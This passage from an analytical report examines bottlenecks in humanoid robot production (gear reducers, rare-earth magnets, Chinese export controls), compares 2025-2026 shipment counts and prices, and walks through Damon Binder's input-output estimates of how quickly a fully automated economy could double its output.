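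New suppliers are entering the market too. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems long dominated strain wave reducers, but China's Leaderdrive now ranks second, with about 15% of the world market, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*. Spending on these reducers in China may rise from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026, according to industry researchers cited in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). If that 26% growth continued, the market would double by 2028, which is close to Denain and Rivière's estimate without a demand shock. If prices are falling, as they are for robot hands, the number of reducers sold is growing faster than spending.

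EYOU's forecast of a tenfold rise in one year is a sign that single companies can grow much faster. A million joints would be enough for about 45,000 humanoids. But a small firm can hire from its neighbours and buy their spare machines, which a whole industry can't do. Tao and Zhang quote Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, who gets about 80% of his core components from within ten kilometres of his base in Shenzhen and says China took decades to build up these suppliers.

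Carmakers' suppliers could do much of the rest. Zhang Guibing, who runs the robotics unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery, estimates that about 70% of carmaking capabilities carry over to robots, higher than Todd's 50%. Production would still depend on how fast the missing parts arrived, because a robot can't ship until it is complete.

Designers could also use fewer scarce parts. Denain and Rivière's humanoid already has fairly basic hands. The hands on Tesla's humanoid have dozens of small actuators, and if other companies copied them, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, many of them in tiny sizes that existing suppliers may not be equipped to make. Simple grippers avoid this problem, and Physical Intelligence's robots do delicate work with them. A wheeled base would eliminate the reducers in the legs, but the elbows would still need cycloidal reducers unless designers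 changed the elbows too.

If companies solve the reducer shortage, planetary roller screws could be the next bottleneck. These screws turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push, and some humanoids use them to drive their limbs. Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade guide, puts them at about 20% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, more than any other component. It forecasts that a shortage of thread-grinding machines will be the main limit on screw production capacity until 2027 or 2028. Denain and Rivière rank reducers as scarcer, but both sources could be right about different robots, because a humanoid with only rotating joints needs no roller screws.

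Avoiding precision reducers altogether might be the most effective change. Emerson Alden, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that many Chinese humanoids use larger, stronger motors with very little gearing, while Western humanoids more often combine small motors with strain wave reducers. The ceiling of 500,000 a year therefore applies only to designs that use such reducers. But the larger motors need larger magnets, and magnets also have supply problems.

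### Magnets and export controls

Strong, compact motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium and a similar metal, praseodymium, give the magnet its strength. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep it working when the motor gets hot. All four are rare earths, a group of metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another.

A humanoid needs 2 to 4.5 kg of these magnets, according to Alden, and robots with little gearing need the most. Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure play IPO* gives just over 3 kg. Alden calculates that 10 million humanoids a year would use about a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium sold in 2024, and about 12% of the heat-resistant metals dysprosium and terbium. Electric cars already use as much dysprosium and terbium as 26 million humanoids would. Robot companies don't disclose which grade of magnet they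 use, and a grade one step higher or lower would change the figure for these two metals by up to half.

The world's mines and refineries could probably supply enough metal for the higher end of Denain and Rivière's 2030 forecast. Making a billion humanoids a year would take more than ten times the present supply of all four metals. That gap is much smaller than the 1,300-fold gap for reducers, but new mines and refineries may well take longer to open than gear factories.

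The more immediate problem is that most of the supply comes from one country. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in April 2026 that China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets. When China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets in April 2025, exports fell sharply, and some carmakers outside China slowed production or briefly closed factories. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, by Evidence Engineering, reports that Elon Musk said the controls had directly limited production of Tesla's humanoid.

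In October 2025, China announced much wider controls that would have covered foreign-made parts containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended them a month later, after a summit with the United States. On November 9, 2026, the day before the suspension was due to expire, China extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing rules from April 2025, which cover dysprosium and terbium, were never part of the truce and remain in force.

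Other countries are building their own supply, but slowly. Refineries outside China produce enough neodymium and praseodymium for 8 to 9 million humanoids a year, if all of it went to humanoids, but almost no dysprosium or terbium. Making the magnets is harder still. The IEA expects that in 2035 existing magnet plants outside China will meet well under 20% of demand there, even after their planned expansions, and that projection doesn't include a robot boom. Filling the gaps throughout the supply chain would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Selling ten million robots in a single year at $30,000 each would bring in five times that, so money needn't be the obstacle. But equipment might cause delays, because few companies outside China make it and delivery can take several years.

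Robot makers outside China could use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths. Alden says these make a motor about 30% heavier for the same turning force, which is tolerable in most joints but awkward in hands. Robot makers could also save magnets by using smaller motors with higher gear ratios. Alden argues that precision reducers aren't a bottleneck for Western companies, which is believable while those companies make few robots. At several million robots a year, relying on higher gear ratios would leave them short of reducers.

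## What the robot industry's growth in 2025 and 2026 shows

Humanoid makers still build too few robots to have run into the limits on gearboxes and magnets. But their production has grown very fast, almost all of it in China. How far that growth supports a forecast of rapid industrialisation depends on the kind of robots and what buyers do with them.

### Growth from a small base

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast annual production had been doubling since 2022.

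| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production would reach about 75 million a year by 2031 if the trend continued. Denain and Rivière call this projection much more speculative than those for other types of robot. They have more confidence in the growth of four-legged robots, which customers already use for inspection and security. Growth can be slow once a type is established. Production of robot arms, the oldest type, has grown slowly for decades, apart from a new wave of growth in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

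Doubling is easy for a company that makes very little, and the Chinese company PrimeBOT is an extreme example. *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the total number it had built rose from 5,000 to 10,000 in the two weeks to November 8. The factory may simply have been running at a steady 130,000 robots a year, in which case the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after it eight. If the total instead kept doubling every two weeks, it would pass a billion by the following July.

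### Five counts of the same six months

Market research firms differ on how many humanoids companies shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global (SAG) estimates 19,100, according to GDN Online. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates more than 22,000. IDC estimates nearly 25,000, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an alliance of companies counted more than 30,000 humanoid robots shipped by Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a national industry group put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total.

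The table shows how fast shipments would have to double to reach each figure, assuming a steady growth rate from the start of 2025. The 2025 figures for Counterpoint and IDC come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and CGTN (2026).

| Who counted | First half of 2026 | Earlier figure for comparison | Doubling time of shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
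| SAG | 19,100 worldwide | 5,100 in the first half of 2025 | about 6 months |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 worldwide | 16,000 in 2025 | about 6 months |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | 18,000 in 2025 | about 6 months |
| Chinese alliance | over 30,000 from Chinese makers | 14,400 from China in 2025 | about 4 months |
| National industry group | over 40,000 from China | 14,400 from China in 2025 | just over 3 months |

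The last two doubling times are unreliable, because the 14,400 figure comes from a separate report. 廖 warns that this report and the industry group's can't be compared directly, since neither disclosed how it counted shipments. The three research firms each compared their new count with their own count for the first half of 2025. SAG found growth of about 270%, Counterpoint Research nearly 300% and IDC 432%, which correspond to doubling times of five to just over six months.

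Organizations that count shipments may define them differently. The investment bank Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, leaving out prototypes, trial units and robots that makers keep for themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Unitree, one of the two largest makers, reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that in 2025 it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Sales were lower than shipments partly because some customers had not yet formally accepted their robots. The highest of these figures is only about 10% above the lowest, so the choice between them can't explain why one count is nearly twice another.

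Different definitions of a humanoid could explain more. Counterpoint credits AgiBot, the largest maker, with about 9,700 robots and Unitree with more than 7,000. If China shipped 40,000, its other makers must have shipped about 23,000, but Counterpoint's total leaves only about 5,000 for all other companies worldwide. The industry group may have included small, cheap or wheeled robots that Counterpoint left out. Counts vary even for a single company, as IDC credits Unitree with only about 5,000, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.

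AgiBot's own production figures fit Counterpoint's count fairly well. The company had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and shipped about 5,200 in 2025. That leaves at most 15,000 for the first nine months of 2026, and Counterpoint's figures for those months add up to about 14,300. The lower worldwide counts therefore seem a safer basis for measuring growth, at least for the kinds of robots AgiBot makes.

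### Growth after June

Counterpoint found that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Compared with the first half of the year, that implies a doubling time of about eight months. Growth may have slowed a little, although a single quarter is weak evidence. Denain and Rivière assumed a similar slowdown, to a doubling time of nine months, by the end of 2027.

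The growth was also very uneven across companies. AgiBot's share of the quarter's total comes to about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than it averaged in each of the previous two quarters. More than half of the increase came from UBTECH, based in Shenzhen, which went from about 1,000 robots in the first half of the year to nearly 3,200 in the third quarter. Infox.ru attributes UBTECH's growth to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors. A doubling time for the whole industry isn't very informative when one product launch can change the world total this much.

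Forecasts of humanoid robot production and sales have mostly been too low. In April 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected China's output to grow by 94% over the year, according to I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoid robots in China. Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 worldwide would be reached with only 12,000 more robots in the last quarter, and SAG's forecast of 60,000 would be reached with 22,000 more if Counterpoint's count is right.

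Zhang reports that China itself expects to make more than 100,000 in 2026. Cheap consumer robots could account for much of the difference. If PrimeBOT kept making 5,000 every two weeks, it would have made nearly 29,000 by the end of the year, more than Counterpoint's combined count for AgiBot and Unitree over the first nine months.

Forecasts for 2030 have risen too, but they assume much slower growth than today's. In April, IDC predicted in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that companies would ship 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and in September it raised its forecast to more than 750,000. If companies ship about 55,000 in 2026, annual shipments would have to double roughly once a year to reach the higher forecast. Doubling every six months would bring them to 14 million in 2030. A total of 750,000 is half the lower end of what Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make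 by then after a demand shock, so IDC presumably doesn't expect robots to replace large numbers of workers before 2030.

### Falling prices

Some robots now cost only a few thousand dollars. In October 2025 Unitree offered its R1 humanoid for 39,900 yuan (just under $6,000), according to Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly* (2026). A year later PrimeBOT was selling robots from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). Prices of four-legged robots fell earlier. Denain and Rivière found that the cheapest cost about $1,600, and that Chinese makers had undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

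Average prices are harder to interpret. Koetsier reports from IDC's data that the average price of a humanoid fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But IDC's figures for all of 2025, $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots, give an average of only $24,000. Together, these figures imply that the average was about $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and then rose by half. It's more likely that customers bought a different mix of large and small robots, or that IDC revised its data, than that makers raised their prices that much. The averages therefore can't show how much costs fall with each doubling of production, the number Davidson and Hadshar most needed for their forecast.

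Unitree's accounts are better evidence that shipments have grown faster than spending. By Counterpoint's count, Unitree shipped over a quarter more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its revenue for the half-year was about 1.15 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), only about two-thirds of its revenue for all of 2025. The revenue figures include four-legged robots, so they don't directly give the price of a humanoid. Global Times reports that Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it doesn't seem to be selling at a loss to gain market share.

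Robots for factory work cost far more. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and earned about 820 million yuan from them and related services, according to 廖. That is 760,000 yuan per robot, or roughly $110,000, which is close to the price Davidson and Hadshar assumed and nearly four times the price in Binder's example. Neither forecast depends on today's prices, but a $3,000 companion robot is not evidence that cheap robot workers are available.

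### What buyers do with the robots

Most humanoids are bought for uses other than physical labour. IDC found that research, education, performances and government data centres accounted for 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. At these data centres, robots perform tasks so that developers can record the movements and use the recordings to train better control software. Some robots are therefore bought to help make later robots useful.

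Counterpoint's breakdown is similar. Performances, research and data collection made up over 60% of shipments, and robots that guide or serve customers made up another 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. At the 2025 rate, factories and other users worldwide would have bought about 285,000 robot arms in the same period.

SAG seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports SAG's finding that more than 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier. Much of this disagreement could come from the meaning of "commercial". A theme park that hires a robot to dance is a commercial customer, but IDC would probably count the robot under performances. All three firms agree that the share of robots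 used outside research and shows is rising.

In the largest deployments, robots mostly entertain and serve customers. Since September more than 300 AgiBot robots have worked eight hours a day in a theme park at Hengqin in southern China, performing, guiding visitors and serving in shops, according to the company's account in 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026). Another 100 greet customers and explain products in cookware shops. These are real jobs, and the long hours test the robots' batteries and joints. But a failure such as going silent in front of a visitor matters much less than one in a factory, where a robot that drops a part can hold up a production line.

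Robots in pharmacies do something closer to ordinary physical work. According to Mizuho Bank, the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan run pharmacies where a single robot manages more than 5,000 products. Infox.ru reports that the project has moved from trials to regular operation. Pharmacies suit robots because the shelves stay in the same place and the boxes are light.

Most humanoids in factories and warehouses are still being tested. UBTECH's humanoids have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, according to 廖. To judge whether humanoids could replace workers, a factory owner would need to know how many parts a robot handles per hour, how often a person has to step in and how long it runs before it breaks, none of which can be learned from shipment counts. CATL's claim of 99% reliability is encouraging, but it covers only one task.

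Zhang reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects services to adopt robots before factories or households do. Counterpoint's third-quarter data support this. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth. If this continues, production could keep rising quickly for some time without making it much easier to build more robots.

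### Tesla and other American makers

American companies have shipped very few humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025 (Fortune). Counterpoint estimated that Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of that year's installations, or about 800 robots (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). That count may include robots that Tesla used in its own factories. Agility's RoboFab was making no more than about 500 a year.

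Tesla planned to make several thousand Optimus humanoids in 2025. It missed that target, according to a comparison of robot makers by Japan's Aichi Prefecture (2026), which lists a plan for 100,000 in 2026. Tesla wasn't among Counterpoint's top five makers in either the first half of 2026 or the third quarter. The fifth-placed company shipped 650 robots in the first half and about 800 in the third quarter, so Tesla probably shipped fewer than 1,500 in those nine months.

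Chinese makers have done much better against their targets. AgiBot aimed for more than 10,000 humanoids in 2026 and Unitree for 10,000 to 20,000, and by Counterpoint's count both had passed 10,000 by the end of September. UBTECH, which aimed for 10,000, had shipped only about 4,000. By IDC's count, Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought 78%. In 2025, Chinese companies made about 85%, according to Barclays figures reported in Fortune.

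Tesla's failure to make several thousand humanoids in a year, despite having car plants, engineers and money, is some evidence against the idea that car factories could quickly switch to robots. But a shortage of factory space probably wasn't the cause. Tesla was still testing Optimus in its own plants and planned to present a third version in the summer of 2026, and a company has little reason to mass-produce a design it is about to replace. China's magnet controls also made production harder. Tesla's experience therefore supports Lee's view that robots worth copying take a long time to develop, but it is weaker evidence about how fast a carmaker could copy a finished design.

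### Whether production has run ahead of demand

Robot makers are adding capacity faster than customers have shown they need it. By the end of 2025 UBTECH could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year, fast enough to build all the full-size robots it sold that year in just over two months. Unitree plans a factory for 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 four-legged robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). That is 13 times as many humanoids as it built in 2025. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that mass production has outrun proven demand, and that robots now have to work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that production.

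Unitree had booked sales for 91% of the humanoids it built in 2025, and UBTECH has since raised its 2026 forecast for its factory model from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. But it's unclear whether customers will buy again. A university that has bought a robot for its laboratory may not need a second, and a theme park's visitors may lose interest once dancing robots are common. Government orders for data centres could also stop once the centres have enough robots.

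Chinese makers roughly quadrupled their shipments in a year without anything like a wartime emergency, which is encouraging for people who expect rapid growth. Their customers were paying mostly for novelty and research, so the makers might expand even faster if they had a robot whose work was worth a worker's wage. Lee said that a rapid rise in production would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. By that test, the past year is evidence against his view.

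This growth counts only a little as evidence, though, because many of these robots are much simpler than a robot worker would be. CGTN reports that only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size. A small robot that walks and waves can work with weak joints and basic hands, while one that lifts parts all day needs stronger gearboxes and far more testing. Total production is also only about a tenth of the 500,000 robots a year at which gearboxes would run short, so makers haven't yet had to expand the slowest part of the supply chain. The past two years are good evidence that Chinese industry can quickly supply more of a robot that people want to buy, but very weak evidence about when a robot will be able to replace a worker.

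Counterpoint expects logistics firms, electronics makers and carmakers to use noticeably more humanoids in the first half of 2027. Repeat orders from companies that have already run trials would be much better evidence of useful work than another doubling in shipments, because those buyers will have measured what the robots can do.

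## How fast machines could reproduce themselves

Once robots can do every job in factories, mines and power plants, what limits growth is the time machines take to build another full set of machines, including the equipment that supplies their parts, materials and electricity. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculated from American government statistics that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with today's production methods. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar figure for robots using a rougher method.

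### What industries buy from one another

Binder's data come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how much smelters spend on ore, electricity and machining for each dollar of aluminium they produce. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

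Binder's technical series, *The AI industrial explosion*, uses the 2017 tables, the latest available, which divide the economy into about 400 industries. Its calculation covers about $34 trillion of capital, including $7 trillion of public property such as roads, water systems and power plants. Davidson and Hadshar's first method included only the $5.4 trillion that manufacturers own.

### An economy with one industry

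The method is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy with one product, which serves as both raw material and machinery. Producing one unit a year uses up *a* units as material and ties up *b* units as capital, and the capital wears out at a rate *d* per year. After producers set aside *a* for materials, they have 1 − *a* left to spend on capital. Replacing worn-out capital takes *d* × *b* of this. Expanding the capital at a growth rate *g* takes another *g* × *b*. If producers reinvest everything, these two uses account for all that is left:

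1 − *a* = *b*(*g* + *d*), so *g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

Suppose that half of all output is used as material for further production (*a* = 0.5), that each unit of yearly output needs half a unit of capital (*b* = 0.5), and that a tenth of the capital wears out each year (*d* = 0.1). The economy then grows at a rate of 0.9 a year and doubles in about nine months. If production needs twice as much capital (*b* = 1), the growth rate falls to 0.4 and doubling takes about 21 months.

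The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the amount of capital per unit of output, which depends partly on how many hours the machines run. A plant that runs three shifts instead of one makes far more each year with the same equipment, which lowers *b* and raises the growth rate without any new technology.

### Four hundred industries at once

Industries depend on one another, so the capital that one needs can slow growth in all of them. Imagine that one industry makes machines and another makes steel, that each machine takes half a ton of steel, and that nothing wears out. Machine makers need one machine for every machine they produce per year, and steelmakers need one machine for every ton they produce per year. If you counted only the machine makers' equipment, the growth rate would be 1 per year. But for every machine the machine makers use, the steelmakers need another half a machine,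 so the growth rate is 1 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67 per year. The economy can keep growing at this rate only if it makes two machines for every ton of steel.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries, plus two that he adds for robots and data centres. The numbers *a* and *b* become large tables, or matrices, *A* and *B*. A third matrix, *D*, gives the yearly replacement of worn-out capital, and a list *x* gives the output of each industry. The balance is now:

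*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Solving for both *g* and *x* means finding a mix of industries that can grow without changing its proportions. This is an eigenvalue problem, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that only one such mix has a positive amount of every industry. That mix grows at von Neumann's maximum growth rate.

In that mix, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction nearly 20%, up from under 5%. These shares are rough, because prices would change too. Reaching this mix would take time, but a planner with a long horizon would still aim for it. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes "turnpike theorems", which prove that the best long-run path is almost the same as the path of fastest expansion, much as the quickest route for a long drive usually includes a detour to a motorway.

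### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

The equations above assume that new capital starts work at once. In practice there is a lag between committing resources to a factory and its first output. Let *r* be the growth rate without any lag and *L* the lag in years. The capital that enters service today comes from projects that builders began *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*). The growth rate is therefore:

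*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

Because *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values until the two sides match. If *r* is 0.9, the doubling time with no lag is nine months. A half-year lag gives a growth rate of about 0.65 and a doubling time of 13 months, and a two-year lag gives about 0.40 and 21 months.

The term e^(−*gL*) is also the share of all capital, including unfinished projects, that is already in operation. With *r* at 0.9 and a two-year lag, this share is 45%. If machines became ten times as productive, raising *r* to 9, the growth rate would rise only to about 1.07, because the economy would start new projects so quickly that 88% of its capital would be unfinished at any time and producing nothing. With long lags, each tenfold gain in productivity adds a roughly fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by ten.

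For real industries, Binder uses one lag for structures and another for equipment. He sets the lag for a structure at about half its construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones sit idle only briefly. A factory that takes two years to build, which is typical in Western countries, therefore has a lag of about one year. With a six-month lag for equipment as well, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.54, and the economy doubles in 15 months. Slow construction reduces growth considerably, but it can't by itself lengthen the doubling time from one year to ten.

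### The results, one cost at a time

The next table shows how the maximum growth rate falls as Binder adds each cost to those above it. The middle column is for plants that are staffed around the clock, as in a war, but stop as normal for maintenance and cooling. The right-hand column is for plants that never stop. Binder expects robots to fall somewhere between the two.

| Costs included | Normal stoppages: growth rate (doubling time) | No stoppages: growth rate (doubling time) |
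|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Lags of one month for equipment and six for structures | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

The cost of robots and computing has surprisingly little effect on growth. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works day and night and so replaces about four full-time workers. A server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can handle the mental work of about 130 workers. On these assumptions, building robots and data centres uses only about 2% of the economy's output. If both were ten times as expensive, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the economy would double in a year and a half.

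Today's robots are worse than even the tenfold case, which Binder calls pessimistic. UBTECH's factory humanoids cost nearly four times as much as his $30,000 robot. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed also does less than a third as much as one that works at human speed around the clock. Together, the higher price and lower output make the equivalent of an hour of human work about 13 times as expensive as Binder assumes, even if the robot could do every job. Mass production and better control should improve both price and output a lot.

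Computing needs are even more uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could plausibly be 100 times too high or too low. In a reply to a reader, posted as djbinder, he acknowledged that growth could slow substantially if AI systems needed 1,000 times as much computing. He doubts the slowdown would last long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

The result holds beyond American industry. Binder repeated the calculation with free labour for 18 rich countries, using coarser data. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts, he found growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, which means doubling times of 12 to 21 months. He found no reliable data for China, where most robots are made, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industries use more labour and less capital.

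### What four hundred industries can hide

Even 400 industries are too few to show every bottleneck. Robot gearboxes, chip-making machines and rare-earth magnets are small parts of much larger industries. Binder's capital data are coarser, with only about 70 groups. The calculation therefore treats a product that needs unusually slow or expensive equipment as if it were typical of its group.

Computer chips are an obvious worry because chip plants are expensive and take years to build. Binder, again as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, and that such an economy could make up for slow construction with a larger chip industry. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

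This reply works fairly well for the long run. If a chip plant takes three years to build, a growing economy can start more plants earlier. The reply is much weaker for the first few doublings, because the maximum growth rate applies only once every industry has reached the right size relative to the others. A thousandfold shortage of gearboxes could delay growth for years without changing the maximum rate.

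### Ore and fuel

Rapid growth would also require mining poorer ores and drilling deeper wells, which takes more equipment per ton. This makes little difference for most metals. Iron ore, for example, is so plentiful that mining ten times as much would raise the capital needed per ton by at most 40%.

Copper is harder to obtain. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. An economy five times as large as today's would have to use ore that is about 0.25% copper, which takes twice as much mining equipment per ton of copper. At ten times today's size, the ore would be close to 0.1% copper. Below that level, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch most wiring to aluminium, which is very abundant, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier.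 Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

Oil is a far bigger problem. People have used about half of all recoverable oil, and about 1.5 trillion barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that making it five times as large would take at least 2.5 trillion. At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, an economy the size of today's would quadruple in 21 months, so industry would have to replace oil almost immediately.

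Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would do catastrophic damage to the climate, so Binder also calculated how fast an economy could grow if it ran entirely on electricity. The maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Both figures use the lower equipment costs that forecasters expect by 2030. Four hours of storage wouldn't power factories through a winter night, as Binder has since agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

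The table above therefore looks too optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. Binder allows for the switch by doubling mining and fuel costs, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. If lags slowed an electric economy by the same proportion as the one in the table, its growth rate would be about 0.4, and it would double in about 21 months. His article for general readers also gives a doubling time closer to two years than one for an economy without fossil fuels.

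One objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to increase production 30-fold. Binder's figures clearly support this for oil, since 30-fold growth takes about five doublings and cheap oil would run out after two. But the objection applies to today's mix of materials. Alternatives such as nuclear plants, solar panels and aluminium cables already exist, and switching to them would slow growth considerably without stopping it.

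### Who would use so much output

Every row of the table except the last assumes that owners reinvest everything. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since firms couldn't find workers for many extra factories. Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the flow of goods to consumers would double every 20 months. That growth rate is roughly half of 0.79 a year. Halving the rate of 0.59 a year, which allows for lags and more expensive fuel, gives a doubling time of 28 months.

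The last row uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later, and gives a doubling time of just over two years with normal stoppages. In the model, a single planner decides for everyone, but Binder thinks competition would push real owners to save more. For example, if two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything will produce more than twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

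A rapidly growing economy would mostly make machinery, metals and buildings, and its main customers would be other factories. A maker of machine tools can keep selling them for as long as factory owners want to expand, even if nobody wants another car. This answers the common objection that nobody would buy so much output, because if car production doubled every month, people would soon have to buy a new car every other day.

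People could also use a lot more than they have now. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Demand would grow that much only if people could pay, and workers who had lost their wages to robots might not be able to unless governments or the robots' owners shared the proceeds.

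The objection is therefore weak for the first few doublings and stronger afterwards. Investors build factories because they expect demand for what the factories will eventually make. Once everyone was rich, investors would need another reason to keep expanding. Military rivalry is probably the most likely one, because governments in an arms race keep wanting more weapons.

### Offices, cheap machines and the methods of 1947

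The results so far assume that each industry keeps its 2017 methods and replaces its workers with robots. In the third part of his series, Binder asked how much faster the economy could grow if managers chose methods to suit very cheap labour, without inventing anything new. He estimated a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Binder began with the change he trusts most, which was to remove things that firms buy only because they employ people, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and truck cabs. He also gave each industry its own lags, assuming that AGI would eliminate waits for permits and build as fast as the fastest builders do now. With these shorter lags, removing these purchases raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, which gives a doubling time of about nine months.

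Factories could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment when interest rates are 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, it would be better to build a less durable machine and spend the savings on another one. In the formula for one industry, if production needs one unit of capital per unit of output and a tenth of that capital wears out each year, the growth rate is 0.4. Using 30% less capital per unit of output would raise the growth rate to 0.56, even if 15% of the capital then wore out each year.

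Binder considered two further changes. AGI might run the average plant more like the best ones, and industries might use more robot workers in place of specialised machinery. All four changes together bring the growth rate to about 1.3 or 1.4, and the doubling time to around six months.

Older production methods could raise the maximum growth rate further. Binder found that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with machines. This made each worker more productive but raised the capital needed per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per ton of steel. If robots made labour cheap enough, the older design could be the better investment.

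To test this, Binder had a computer choose the best combination of methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for up to 97 products. When he included only products he could compare reliably in physical units, such as tons of steel, and removed the costs of human workers, the growth rate was 1.12 per year, which would double the economy in just over seven months. Including products that were harder to compare, and assuming better management and shorter-lived equipment, raised the rate to 1.7 or 1.8, a doubling time of under five months.

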